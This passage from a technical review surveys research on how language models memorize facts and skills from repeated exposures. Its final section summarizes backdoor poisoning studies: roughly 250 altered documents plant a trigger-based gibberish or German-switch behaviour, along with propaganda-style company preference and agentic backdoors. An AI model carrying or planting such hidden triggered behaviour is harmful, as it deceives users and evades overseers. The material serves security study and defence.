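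Further experiments suggest that the formula for *m* captures only part of the harm. When Lu and Zhang let noise affect only Adam's divisor, the model behaved as if it had a lower learning rate, and the harm shrank as training went on. Noise in the update itself did lasting harm, which made up about two thirds of the total when the noise was twice as large as the 4-bit errors. Raising the learning rate to make up for the smaller steps did not help. The formula still ranked 17 kinds of rounding and noise almost perfectly by how much harm they did, though it underestimated some of the milder ones. The largest of these models has fewer than 100 million parameters, so the multipliers may be different in a commercial model.

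In one variant, Lu and Zhang switched from 4-bit to 16-bit training for the last fifth of the run. Facts that first appeared after the switch still had about half the original disadvantage, even though the model had never trained on them in 4-bit. The number of exposures a fact needs therefore depends partly on the model's earlier training.

### Reciting a passage

Reciting a passage requires the model to get a long run of tokens right, so small gains in probability can go unnoticed for longer. The early study *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* tested whether GPT-Neo models could reproduce the next 50 tokens of a training passage exactly. The share of passages recited rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, and also with the logarithms of model size and prompt length. A model with ten times as many parameters recited about 19 percentage points more of the passages.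 The model with 6 billion parameters recited 33% of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. Guessing explains only a little of this, since GPT-2 models, which had trained on other data, completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

The effect of the number of copies was less regular in other models. T5 models, which learn by filling in gaps, recited passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196. Many passages in the first group were mostly blank space, which is easy to predict. Comparisons based on natural text generally have this problem, because frequently copied passages differ from others in many ways besides the number of copies.

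Wei and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing at random which texts to insert 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The model with 8 billion parameters memorized more than the smaller one at every number of copies, and its memorization became measurable with fewer copies. The number of copies needed also depended on how memorization was measured. With four copies of a Wikipedia passage in 100 billion tokens, the larger model gave the passage a clearly higher probability than it would have with none, but its ability to recite such passages began to differ only at 16 copies.

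The prompt similarly affects how well a model recalls personal details. After training on 16 copies of a biography, the same model could almost always supply a missing detail when the prompt included the rest of the text, but did so much less often when the prompt gave only the name. Models trained on paraphrases instead of exact copies did better with only the name, at least when there were many copies.

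### What a model keeps from one exposure

Some passages that a model seems to memorize after one exposure are predictable enough that it could produce them without seeing them. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that 6% of the passages a 6.9-billion-parameter model could recite were rare in its training data, and they read these by hand. Just over half followed a template whose variable parts were already in the prompt. Others were slight variations of common texts, or followed a simple pattern such as counting upwards. In some cases, a checkpoint from before the passage appeared in training could already produce it.

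Huang and colleagues then tested single exposures by inserting a new passage into one batch. The model's recitation peaked 25 to 100 steps later, reaching about 12 tokens in a row with a batch of 128 sequences. It was shorter with larger batches, presumably because each passage contributes less to the gradient. When they shuffled the passage's tokens into a meaningless order, the model recited only about five. The original pretraining used batches of 1,024 sequences, so a model of this size is very unlikely to have learned an arbitrary passage by heart from one exposure.

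A single exposure can still leave a model able to recognize a text. In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, Howard and Whitaker (2023) fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice science questions for three epochs. The loss dropped suddenly from 0.8 to 0.5 at the start of the second epoch and to below 0.2 at the start of the third, but changed little within each epoch. The most natural explanation is that one exposure had made each question familiar. In another run, they lowered the learning rate towards the end of the first epoch, and the model predicted the questions from that part less well when it saw them again. The experiment was informal, but several other developers told them they had seen the same pattern.

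*Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023) distinguishes recognizing a sentence from recalling it. After training on a few examples, even small language models could tell a familiar sentence from a new one more reliably than people do in similar experiments. Recalling a sentence from its beginning took more exposures, but after three, most models could do it almost perfectly. Further training on other text damaged recall much more than recognition.

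Three exposures is far fewer than the ten to a hundred that facts needed in Lu and Zhang's web text, but the tasks and conditions differ. A test given soon after a few concentrated exposures measures close to peak performance, whereas a fact in a large corpus has to be retained for thousands of training steps between exposures.

### Models learn to memorize

Larger models can store more, but this doesn't explain why they also need fewer exposures to store any one thing. Better knowledge of language could be the reason, since a half-predictable passage leaves less to learn. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, ruled this out by training models on random sequences of 100 bits, in which nothing is predictable. They drew from 100,000 such sequences according to Zipf's law, which also roughly describes word frequencies in a language.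 The probability of drawing the sequence of rank *k* was proportional to 1/*k*, so the tenth most common sequence appeared a tenth as often as the first. They counted a sequence as memorized when the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

Rare sequences needed fewer presentations than common ones. The number of presentations before memorization, *n*ₖ, fell with rank approximately as

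*n*ₖ ∼ *k*^(−α)

with α about 0.7 in models with 12 layers and 0.85 in models with one. In a 12-layer model, a sequence ten times rarer than another needed about a fifth as many presentations. Rare sequences have no advantage in themselves, but the model gets through most of their presentations later in training. Memorizing must therefore have become easier over time.

Nguyen and colleagues worked out how much easier. Let *r*(*t*) be the number of bits that a presentation at time *t* adds to the model's memory of a sequence, and let *R*(*t*) be the sum of *r* up to that time. If the sequence of rank *k* comes up with probability *p*ₖ, the model has learned about *p*ₖ*R*(*t*) bits of it by time *t*. It finishes memorizing the sequence at the time τₖ when

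*p*ₖ*R*(τₖ) = 100

Suppose that *r* grows as a power of time, *t*^β. Then *R* grows as *t*^(β+1). Let the probabilities fall with rank as *k*^(−ρ), where ρ is 1 in this experiment. A sequence has had *n*ₖ = *p*ₖτₖ presentations by the time the model memorizes it, so τₖ = *n*ₖ/*p*ₖ, which grows as *k*^(ρ−α). Putting these into the equation gives

*k*^(−ρ) × *k*^((ρ−α)(β+1)) = constant

The left side can only be constant for every rank if the exponents cancel, so (ρ − α)(β + 1) = ρ, and therefore

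β = α / (ρ − α)

For the 12-layer models, β is about 2.3, so each presentation becomes five times as effective whenever training time doubles. For the one-layer models, β is about 5.7, or a fifty-fold increase per doubling. The one-layer estimate is very uncertain because α is close to 1, where a small error in α changes β a lot. The growth eventually stops. Models of all sizes followed nearly the same curve, but the larger ones followed it further, to rarer sequences that needed even fewer presentations.

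As a direct test, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences with new random ones after 40,000 steps. Accuracy immediately fell to chance, since the old sequences don't help predict the new ones, but it then rose much faster than it had at the start of training. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after one exposure.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the model's ability to memorize quickly to a division of work between its parts. A transformer, the usual design for language models, has attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process the result. In the one-layer models, the heads learned to pass on a compact description of the sequence so far, which also worked for sequences the model had never seen. The feed-forward layers stored the sequences themselves. Learning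 to memorize quickly did not prevent forgetting, and by the end of training on the new set, the model had completely lost the old one. When the researchers put back the old feed-forward layers and kept the new attention heads, the model could recall part of the old set again.

Pretraining had already shown a similar benefit in image models. Orhan (2022), in *Can deep learning match the efficiency of human visual long-term memory*, showed models 2,500 pictures and tested whether the models could tell those pictures from new ones. Models without earlier training needed dozens of exposures to match people who had seen each picture once, while pretrained models needed about ten. Pretraining on photographs of objects helped about as much as pretraining on video from cameras worn by babies, which suggests the models had learned something general about storing pictures. But the benefit didn't extend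 fully to random noise, which pretrained models remembered less well than real pictures.

The evidence is mixed on whether language models memorize more from each exposure as training continues. Huang and colleagues inserted the same passages into checkpoints from different points in training, and the later checkpoints recited longer stretches after the same number of exposures. This was true even of the shuffled passages, so better knowledge of English can't be the whole explanation. Chang and colleagues found no increase in the effect of an exposure between 170 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. But the two results cover different periods, since the latest checkpoint in Huang and colleagues' comparison had trained on about 170 billion tokens, where Chang and colleagues' comparison begins. Perhaps language models improve at memorizing early in pretraining and then level off, as the models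 trained on random bits eventually did.

If so, the number of exposures needed to learn a fact falls during training, and falls more in larger models. Figures from small models trained from scratch, such as Lu and Zhang's, are then probably too high for a large model that first sees the fact late in pretraining. A document seen in the first few billion tokens is harder to retain, because the model is still poor at storing it and has the rest of training to forget it.

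## Why a model can ignore data that make up a small share of its training

Gu and colleagues found that exposures don't always add up, so a model can fail to learn a fact even when it keeps appearing often enough to outpace forgetting. In one run, each biography came up about every 150 steps, far more often than the learnability threshold of Chang and colleagues would require. After about 3,000 appearances of each biography, the model still did no better than guessing.

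### Two sharp transitions

Gu and colleagues mixed synthetic biographies into FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on this mixture. Each time a biography appeared, its sentences had a new order and a new choice of wording, so lack of variety does not explain any failure to learn them. When biographies made up 10% of the tokens in a standard run of 32 billion, each of the 320,000 people appeared about 100 times.

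They first fixed the ratio and varied the model's size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The smallest models recalled almost nothing. Above a certain size, accuracy climbed quickly past 60%, and lower ratios raised this critical size. A small model's failure on a dataset therefore doesn't reliably predict how a larger model will do.

They then fixed the size at 70 million parameters and varied the ratio, with three runs at each value:

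| Mixing ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4% |
| 0.15 | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

Guessing would score about 0.4%, so the model learned nothing measurable at a ratio of 0.2. A model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million people to learn had near-zero accuracy up to a ratio of 0.3, then reached 80% at 0.4. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed a similar jump, but they trained on only one or two billion tokens, so they might have failed at low ratios only because each person appeared too few times.

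Short training and lack of capacity don't explain the smaller models' failures. At a ratio of 0.2, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times longer, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, and the 410-million-parameter model four times longer, for about 200 appearances each. Accuracy stayed near zero in both. Five facts about each of 320,000 people come to about 15 million bits, and the 70-million-parameter model could hold about 140 million at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) gives a similar capacity, about 2.2 bits per parameter.

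If each biography needed a fixed number of appearances, halving the ratio would double the training required. In fact the requirement grew much faster. For ratios of 0.3 and above, the number of steps *T* that the 70-million-parameter model needed to reach 40% accuracy closely followed

*T* ∝ e^(1.51/*r*)

where *r* is the mixing ratio. By this formula, going from a ratio of 0.5 to 0.25 multiplies the number of steps by about 21. The true number at 0.25 was more than twice what the formula predicts, so halving the ratio made training over 40 times longer and raised the appearances needed per person more than twentyfold.

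The number of steps between a biography's appearances does not seem to be the cause. With a larger batch, each biography reappears after fewer steps, but batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences gave similar results, and the smallest did slightly better.

### What a bit of capacity is worth

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold as competition for capacity. Training lowers the average loss over all tokens, and there is always more to learn from web text. They compare a well-trained model to the solution of a knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag with limited space by choosing the items worth the most for their size. Here the space is the model's capacity, and the value of a bit is how much storing it lowers the average loss.

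Let *f* be the frequency of a fact, meaning the fraction of all next-token predictions that depend on it. If we measure loss in bits, storing one bit about the fact lowers the loss by one bit each time the fact comes up, and so lowers the average loss by *f*. The alternative is to use that bit for web text. Let *W*(*M*) be the loss on web text when *M* bits of capacity go to it. One more bit lowers this loss by −*W*′(*M*), the downward slope of the curve. Web text makes up 1 − *r* of the tokens, so the fact is worth storing only if

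*f* > (1 − *r*) × (−*W*′(*M*))

Loss on web text falls with model size roughly as a power law,

*W*(*M*) = *C* + *A* *M*^(−α)

where *C* is the loss that remains however large the model is. Differentiating this gives −*W*′(*M*) = α*A* *M*^(−α−1). When *r* is small, 1 − *r* is close to 1, and the threshold frequency is

*f** ≈ α*A* / *M*^(α+1)

A larger model gains less from another bit of web text, so rarer facts become worth storing.

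The transition is sharp because all the biographies are equally common. Storing a bit about one person lowers the loss as much as storing a bit about any other, so below the threshold none are worth storing, and slightly above it nearly all are. When the corpus contains only biographies, no other data compete with them for capacity, and the number of facts the model stores grows in proportion to its size.

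As an example, take a model with a capacity of 10⁸ bits, or about 50 million parameters, and suppose that its loss on web text is 1 bit per token above *C*. Gu and colleagues measured α at about 0.283. One more bit of capacity lowers the web loss by 0.283 × 1 ÷ 10⁸ ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁹, so a fact is worth storing if it comes up at least once in about 350 million tokens. Larger models have lower thresholds:

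| Parameters | Threshold frequency | Appearances needed in 10¹² tokens | Appearances needed in 10¹³ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 2,800 | 28,000 |
| 500 million | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 150 | 1,500 |
| 5 billion | 7.7 × 10⁻¹² | 8 | 77 |

Suppose each of the 500 clock-repair documents states the same fact once. If the models are trained on the corpus of 10¹² tokens, the smallest should ignore the fact and the other two should store it. If they are trained on the corpus of 10¹³ tokens, only the largest should store it.

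The starting figure of 1 bit is an assumption, but it gives thresholds of a plausible size. In the experiments, the 70-million-parameter model began to learn biographies when each appeared about once in 100 million tokens. The last row of the table is less realistic, because eight appearances in a trillion tokens would rarely be enough in practice. The theory describes a model that has trained for as long as necessary, so it gives only the lowest frequency at which learning is possible.

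### How the threshold falls with model size

To test the power law, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 invented people into 100 groups, made some groups much more common than others, and gave the biographies only 1% of the training tokens. For each model size, they found the most common group on which accuracy fell below 80%. The frequency of that group was inversely proportional to the model's size to the power of 1.15, close to the 1.28 that the theory predicts from α. A model with ten times as many parameters could learn facts about 14 times rarer, compared with the 19 times that the theory predicts. Models learned the common groups even at a ratio of 0.01, which shows that the ratios of about 0.3 in the other experiments don't apply generally. Learning depends on how often each fact appears, and when the tokens are split among 320,000 people, each person gets very few.

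Gu and colleagues also tested existing models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about facts from Wikidata. They used monthly views of the matching Wikipedia pages to approximate how often each fact appears in training data, and found the lowest popularity above which each model answered 60% of questions correctly. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, this threshold generally fell as a power of model size, though at different rates. They then fitted a single relationship to 30 models and used it to estimate the size of GPT-4, which OpenAI has not disclosed, at 514 billion parameters. The 95% interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion, so size and threshold are only loosely related across families. The test also doesn't show that real facts have a sharp threshold, because accuracy that rises gradually with popularity would also cross 60% at some point.

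### The same transition for a skill

The slope-calculation task shows the same two transitions. Gu and colleagues took OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and replaced every page containing the word "slope" with worked examples of the task. They trained models on a mix of this collection and FineWeb-Edu, then tested them on new questions. Accuracy jumped when either the model's size or the collection's share of the tokens passed a threshold. When the collection made up 40% of the tokens, a model reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3.5 million different examples, which cover less than 5% of the possible questions.

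Finding the largest number in a list of 30 took far fewer examples. A 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy on new lists after fewer than 3,500 different examples, although there are 10⁶⁰ possible lists. The examples made up less than 0.02% of the mathematical collection, which supplied half of the training tokens. This task also had thresholds for both model size and ratio.

In both experiments, however, the ratio is the whole mathematical collection's share of the training data. Raising it adds other pages about mathematics along with the examples, and those pages may also help the model learn the task. So we can't infer from the jumps how common the examples themselves have to be.

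### Fewer facts or shorter ones

If a model ignores facts because each one is too rare, discarding some of them should help it learn the rest, provided that the dataset keeps its share of the tokens. Training then repeats the remaining facts more often. Gu and colleagues tested this with a 410-million-parameter model, 1.28 million people and a ratio of 0.2:

| People kept | Appearances of each | Facts recalled about people kept | Facts recalled about all 1.28 million |
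|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 50 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 80 | 2% | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 89 | 71% | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 100 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 200 | 94% | 23.5% |

Discarding nearly half of the people raised the number of facts recalled about a hundredfold. The bottom row is also the best evidence that a person's share of the training data matters separately from the number of times their biography appears. In the longer run, a model of the same size saw all 1.28 million biographies about 200 times each, at the same ratio, and recalled almost nothing. The bottom-row model recalled 94% of the facts after 200 appearances. The main difference is that each person in the bottom row had four times the share of the training tokens.

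Raising the ratio to 0.3 without removing any people left recall at chance and lowered the model's average score on five general tests by 2.1 percentage points relative to training on web text alone. The runs with fewer people lowered that average by about 1 point.

The method also worked on real text. Gu and colleagues collected the opening paragraphs of about 275,000 Wikipedia biographies, added ten paraphrases of each, and continued training a 410-million-parameter model, mixing in these texts at a ratio of 0.1. Keeping only half of the people quadrupled the number of birth dates the model recalled. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites other recent work in which discarding data helped models use limited capacity better.

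Rewriting the facts compactly also makes each one more frequent, without discarding any. Gu and colleagues reduced each Wikipedia biography to a line with a name, a birth date and an occupation, and added these lines to the full texts while keeping the ratio at 0.1. When the lines had 10% as many tokens as the original dataset, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, each fact appeared about three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many. We would expect such disproportionate gains near a threshold.

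The best amount of repetition probably depends on the model. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) repeated 100 million tokens of mathematical and scientific text, which made up 80% of the training tokens in every run. A model with 50 million parameters had a lower loss on new text of the same kind with 16 passes than with eight. At 520 million parameters, the loss was about 0.5 lower with eight passes, even though the eight-pass run was half as long. This loss measures how well a model predicts new text, which suffers when the model memorizes the old text too closely. More repetition could therefore still help a model recall the repeated facts.

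### Competition during training

The capacity theory compares finished models, so it can't explain why the number of steps grows so quickly near the threshold. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, looks for the cause in the training process. A skill may need several parts of the network to work together, and an incomplete set may not lower the loss at all. Updates from other text undo the parts before the skill is complete. When examples of the skill make up a larger share of each batch, the parts form faster than other text undoes them.

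Dong continued training a 70-million-parameter model on web text mixed with passages of repeated tokens, which teach a model to continue a sequence by copying its earlier occurrence. This copying skill did not appear in any of 12 runs with these passages at 26% of tokens or less, but it appeared in four of five runs at 28%. Using a batch eight times larger did not help at 20%. Larger models had a lower threshold, about 17% at 410 million parameters. Dong presents the exact values as specific to the experiment, and the runs were short compared with full pretraining.

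In a smaller model, Dong diluted a skill with three kinds of background. There was no threshold when the background was random tokens, which contain nothing to learn, or a single other skill, which the model mastered quickly. A threshold appeared only when the background consisted of 24 other skills, too many for the model's attention heads to learn, so there was always something left to learn. After the skill had formed, it also tended to disappear when its share fell to about the same threshold. These results support the idea of competition but don't favour training dynamics over capacity. Extra capacity doesn't help with random tokens or with a skill the model has already mastered, so the theory of Gu and colleagues leads to the same prediction.

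Limited capacity may itself cause the forgetting. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two artificial tasks. One task was to compare tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was a form of addition. The examples appeared at rates from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare, and they could also solve examples they had not trained on.

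They then kept the share of the comparison task constant but changed its spacing, inserting either one example in every batch or 100 examples in every hundredth batch. The model's loss on the task was higher when the gaps were wider. In a simplified mathematical version of the experiment, narrow networks forgot what they had learned from each group of examples before the next group arrived, while wider networks remembered enough to keep improving. In a 20-million-parameter language model, the updates for ordinary text often overlapped with the direction that affected the task, whereas in a 1-billion-parameter model the two were almost independent. This is probably why larger models retain more of the task, since they can learn the common material with updates that leave some parameters mostly unchanged.

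### Skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model learns many separate facts and skills, called quanta. Under this hypothesis, a model either has a quantum or doesn't, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. This would explain why a model's average loss falls smoothly as it grows even though particular abilities appear suddenly, since the loss averages over many small jumps.

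They assume that the quantum of rank *k* is useful for a fraction *p*ₖ of training examples, which falls as *k*^(−(α+1)), and that every quantum needs the same number of examples, τ. A dataset of *D* examples contains about *Dp*ₖ examples of quantum *k*, so the last one learned is the one for which

*Dp*ₙ = τ

The number of quanta learned, *n*, therefore grows as (*D*/τ)^(1/(α+1)). Learning a skill that is ten times rarer than another takes a dataset ten times larger, but the same number of examples of that skill. Model size also limits *n*, because if every quantum takes up *c* parameters, a model with *N* parameters has room for only the *N*/*c* most common. Under this hypothesis, 500 documents teach a skill equally well in a corpus of any size, as long as the model has room for it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the argument to repeated data, where more passes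 over a corpus cannot supply rare skills that it doesn't contain.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 small tasks of varying frequency, each to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 add up to an odd or an even number. Networks learned each task suddenly, roughly from the most common to the rarest, while the average loss fell smoothly. But the number of steps needed to learn a task of frequency *p* grew as *p*^(−0.81), whereas the hypothesis predicts *p*^(−1). Multiplying the steps by *p* gives the number of examples, which is proportional to *p*^0.19, so a task ten times rarer needed about 35% fewer examples. Rare sequences also needed fewer presentations in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with random bits, but the biographies showed the opposite. The difference may be that a network can master the common bit tasks completely, which never happens with web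 text, so that the common tasks stop competing with the rare ones.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues compared seven models of different sizes and found that the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at a particular size. Some of these drops may be noise, because there was only one model of each size. On most tokens, the loss fell gradually over several sizes. They suggest that predicting these tokens depends on several quanta at once, but they also say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything is discrete. To look for the quanta, they grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly each would change the model's parameters. Group size fell as a power of rank, with an exponent of 1.24. The hypothesis predicts 1.08, but the measurement is uncertain by at least 0.2, so it can't test the prediction closely.

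Later work supports parts of the hypothesis and revises others. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues found that language models learned the comparison task earlier when it was more frequent. But in their theory, the order in which a model learns skills depends on each skill's frequency multiplied by how much it lowers the loss each time it is useful, so a model can learn a rare skill before a common one if the rare skill lowers the loss by enough. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the hypothesis accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with training steps. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), useful internal features built up gradually before a model suddenly mastered a task, so a model that fails a test of a skill may already have partly learned it.

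Under both the hypothesis and the capacity theory, a small model leaves out the rarest material, but the two differ on what happens when a model has spare capacity. The biographies would have filled only about a tenth of the 70-million-parameter model's capacity, yet it ignored them, because more web text was always available to fill the rest. For facts in web text, the share of the training data therefore matters as well as the number of documents. But backdoors, behaviours a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input, seem to need a nearly fixed number of documents whatever their share.

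## Behaviours learned from a fixed number of documents

Earlier studies of backdoors in pretraining altered a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which is a billion tokens in a corpus of a trillion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead fixed the number of altered documents, so their share shrank as the corpus grew. This security research also measures how few documents can teach a model a new behaviour.

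### 250 documents at four model sizes

Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. They trained four sizes of model from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 altered documents at random through the corpus. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as many and twice as many tokens. With three random seeds for each combination, this made 72 models.

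The altered documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 documents | Tokens between documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion |

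The test for the behaviour compared the perplexity of each model's continuations of 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so it is high for text that is hard to predict. A rise of 50 already means noticeably broken text. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents never produced the behaviour. Models of different sizes also acquired it after seeing similar numbers of documents, most consistently in the runs with 500.

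The experiment rules out a requirement that grows in proportion to the corpus, because the largest model would then have needed over 2,000 documents. The requirement could still have grown slowly. It lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents at each model size, so it could have risen by a factor of up to 2.5 while the corpus grew by a factor of 22.

Model size grew along with the corpus, so the larger models' faster learning could also have hidden some effect of dilution. The extra runs with each of the two smaller models varied the corpus but kept model size fixed. The behaviour again depended on the number of documents, but only over a fourfold range of corpus sizes.

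### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger, by resuming the pretraining of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the share of altered examples in the training data from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended on how many altered examples the model had seen, and their share had little effect. It also made no difference whether the model had already trained on 35,000 batches of ordinary text or 142,000, as long as the learning rate was the same.

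Putting more altered examples in each batch raised the total number needed. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on the behaviour. This is plausible because a hundred similar examples in one batch push the parameters in much the same direction as ten. However, four batches containing only altered examples were enough for a high success rate, so the strength of the signal in each step must matter too. In a large corpus, altered documents would rarely share a batch, so the number of altered documents would nearly equal the number of steps on the behaviour.

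Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 80% success at switching to German with between 50 and 90 altered examples at every dataset size. For *k* altered examples in a dataset of *n*, the success rate approximately followed

success = (2 / *n*)^(0.9^*k*)

In the fitted formula, the number of altered examples (*k*) needed for a given success rate grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size (*n*), so a dataset a hundred times larger requires only about five more altered examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data. The learning rate had a much larger effect than dataset size, and lowering it 16-fold raised the number of examples needed from 20 to 90.

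The order of the data also mattered more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. When all the altered fine-tuning examples came first, the clean examples that followed mostly removed the behaviour, and 100,000 of them brought success close to zero. In pretraining, success at switching to German fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of further training steps on clean data, much as Chang and colleagues found for facts.

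### Subtler and more complex behaviours

Later pretraining studies used smaller models but tested other behaviours. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues studied a preference for one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. Short texts favouring one company made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They measured how often the model gave a new statement favouring that company a higher probability than the same statement with the names swapped.

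Graf and colleagues set the share of altered tokens rather than the number, but multiplying the share by the size of the corpus gives the number. The table pairs models that were trained on similar numbers of altered tokens, at shares that differ tenfold. Each result is the increase, in percentage points, in how often the model preferred the favoured company, compared with a clean model of the same size.

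| Altered tokens | Smaller model, larger share | Larger model, a tenth of the share |
|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million parameters: 9.5 | 709 million parameters: 11.1 |
| About 560,000 | 150 million parameters: 16.0 | 1.3 billion parameters: 11.2 |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million parameters: 18.6 | 709 million parameters: 17.6 |
| About 5.6 million | 150 million parameters: 20.1 | 1.3 billion parameters: 18.7 |

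In three of the four pairs, the results are within two points of each other. The number of documents therefore predicts the effect better than their share of the corpus here too, although model size again changes along with the corpus.

A small number of documents was not enough for a more demanding behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a harmful action learned in pretraining would appear after clean training had turned the model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. They counted a prompt as a success if the model took the action in at least one of 32 attempts. With 250 documents, models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters all had a success rate of 0%. With 2,500, the highest final rate was 1.4%. With 50,000, the rates were 0.6%, 21% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest.

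Each of these figures comes from a single run, and the results at 50,000 documents are erratic, so they cannot establish whether this behaviour takes a fixed number of documents. They do show that the figure of 250 does not apply to every behaviour. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), which also studied agents, found in 161 fine-tuning runs that the number of altered examples mattered rather than their share, but that fewer than 750 were never enough.

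The studies disagree about whether such behaviours survive later training. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, with about half a million altered documents and the more effective of two triggers, the success rate stayed at about 92% through three stages of clean training. Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed most of the preference, and more of it in larger models. At a share of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia to answer German questions in English, it almost completely stopped switching to German. Differences in the later training may explain part of the disagreement, because Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning directly contradicted the behaviour, whereas Hu and colleagues' clean data trained the model to use a computer without correcting what it had learned about the trigger.

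### When clean data help

Adding clean data can even strengthen a behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had a model write 5,000 lists of numbers under an instruction to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for one came from a user called Michael. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, which reduced the share written under the German instruction from 100% to about 5%. With this mixture, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

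Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression, in which the tendency to answer in German is the sum of a weight for the task and a weight for the name Michael. The altered examples always contain both, so they determine only the sum, and training can assign most of it to the task. The ordinary lists contain the task without the German tendency, so adding them forces the task's weight towards zero, and the name's weight must then account for the effect.

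The number of altered examples still mattered. In a similar experiment with outdated bird names, a model trained on 600 altered examples among about 20,000 clean ones adopted a 19th-century persona in 77% of its answers to Michael. With the same total but only 100 altered examples, the rate was 8%. A pretraining corpus contains plenty of text without the trigger, so it probably provides this contrast automatically.

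### Why a fixed number can agree with a share threshold

These results seem to conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that a model ignores facts whose share of the training data is too small. But their threshold falls as models grow, and in the main experiment of Souly and colleagues the model and the corpus grew together. If *M* is the model's size and *D* is the number of training tokens, the capacity theory puts the threshold frequency at

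*f** ∝ *M*^(−1.28)

The number of appearances at the threshold is *f** × *D*. When *D* is always 20 times *M*, this becomes

*N** ∝ *M*^(−1.28) × *M* = *M*^(−0.28)

A 22-fold increase in model size therefore lowers the required number of documents by about 58%, or by about 37% with the exponent of 1.15 that Gu and colleagues measured. In both cases, a threshold expressed as a share of the training data corresponds to a nearly constant number of documents.

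The altered documents were also far above the threshold. Gu and colleagues' threshold is about one appearance in 100 million tokens for a model with 70 million parameters. Extrapolating with the measured exponent gives one in 1.2 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and one in about 40 billion for a model with 13 billion. With 250 documents, the trigger appeared about 25 times more often than the threshold for the smaller of these two models and about 40 times more often for the larger. This is a long extrapolation from biographies to a different behaviour, but the margin is wide.

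Even 100 documents would have been well above these thresholds, so those runs probably failed because the model had too few exposures. Two conditions then apply, and the number of documents needed is roughly

*N* = the larger of *n*₀ and *f** × *D*

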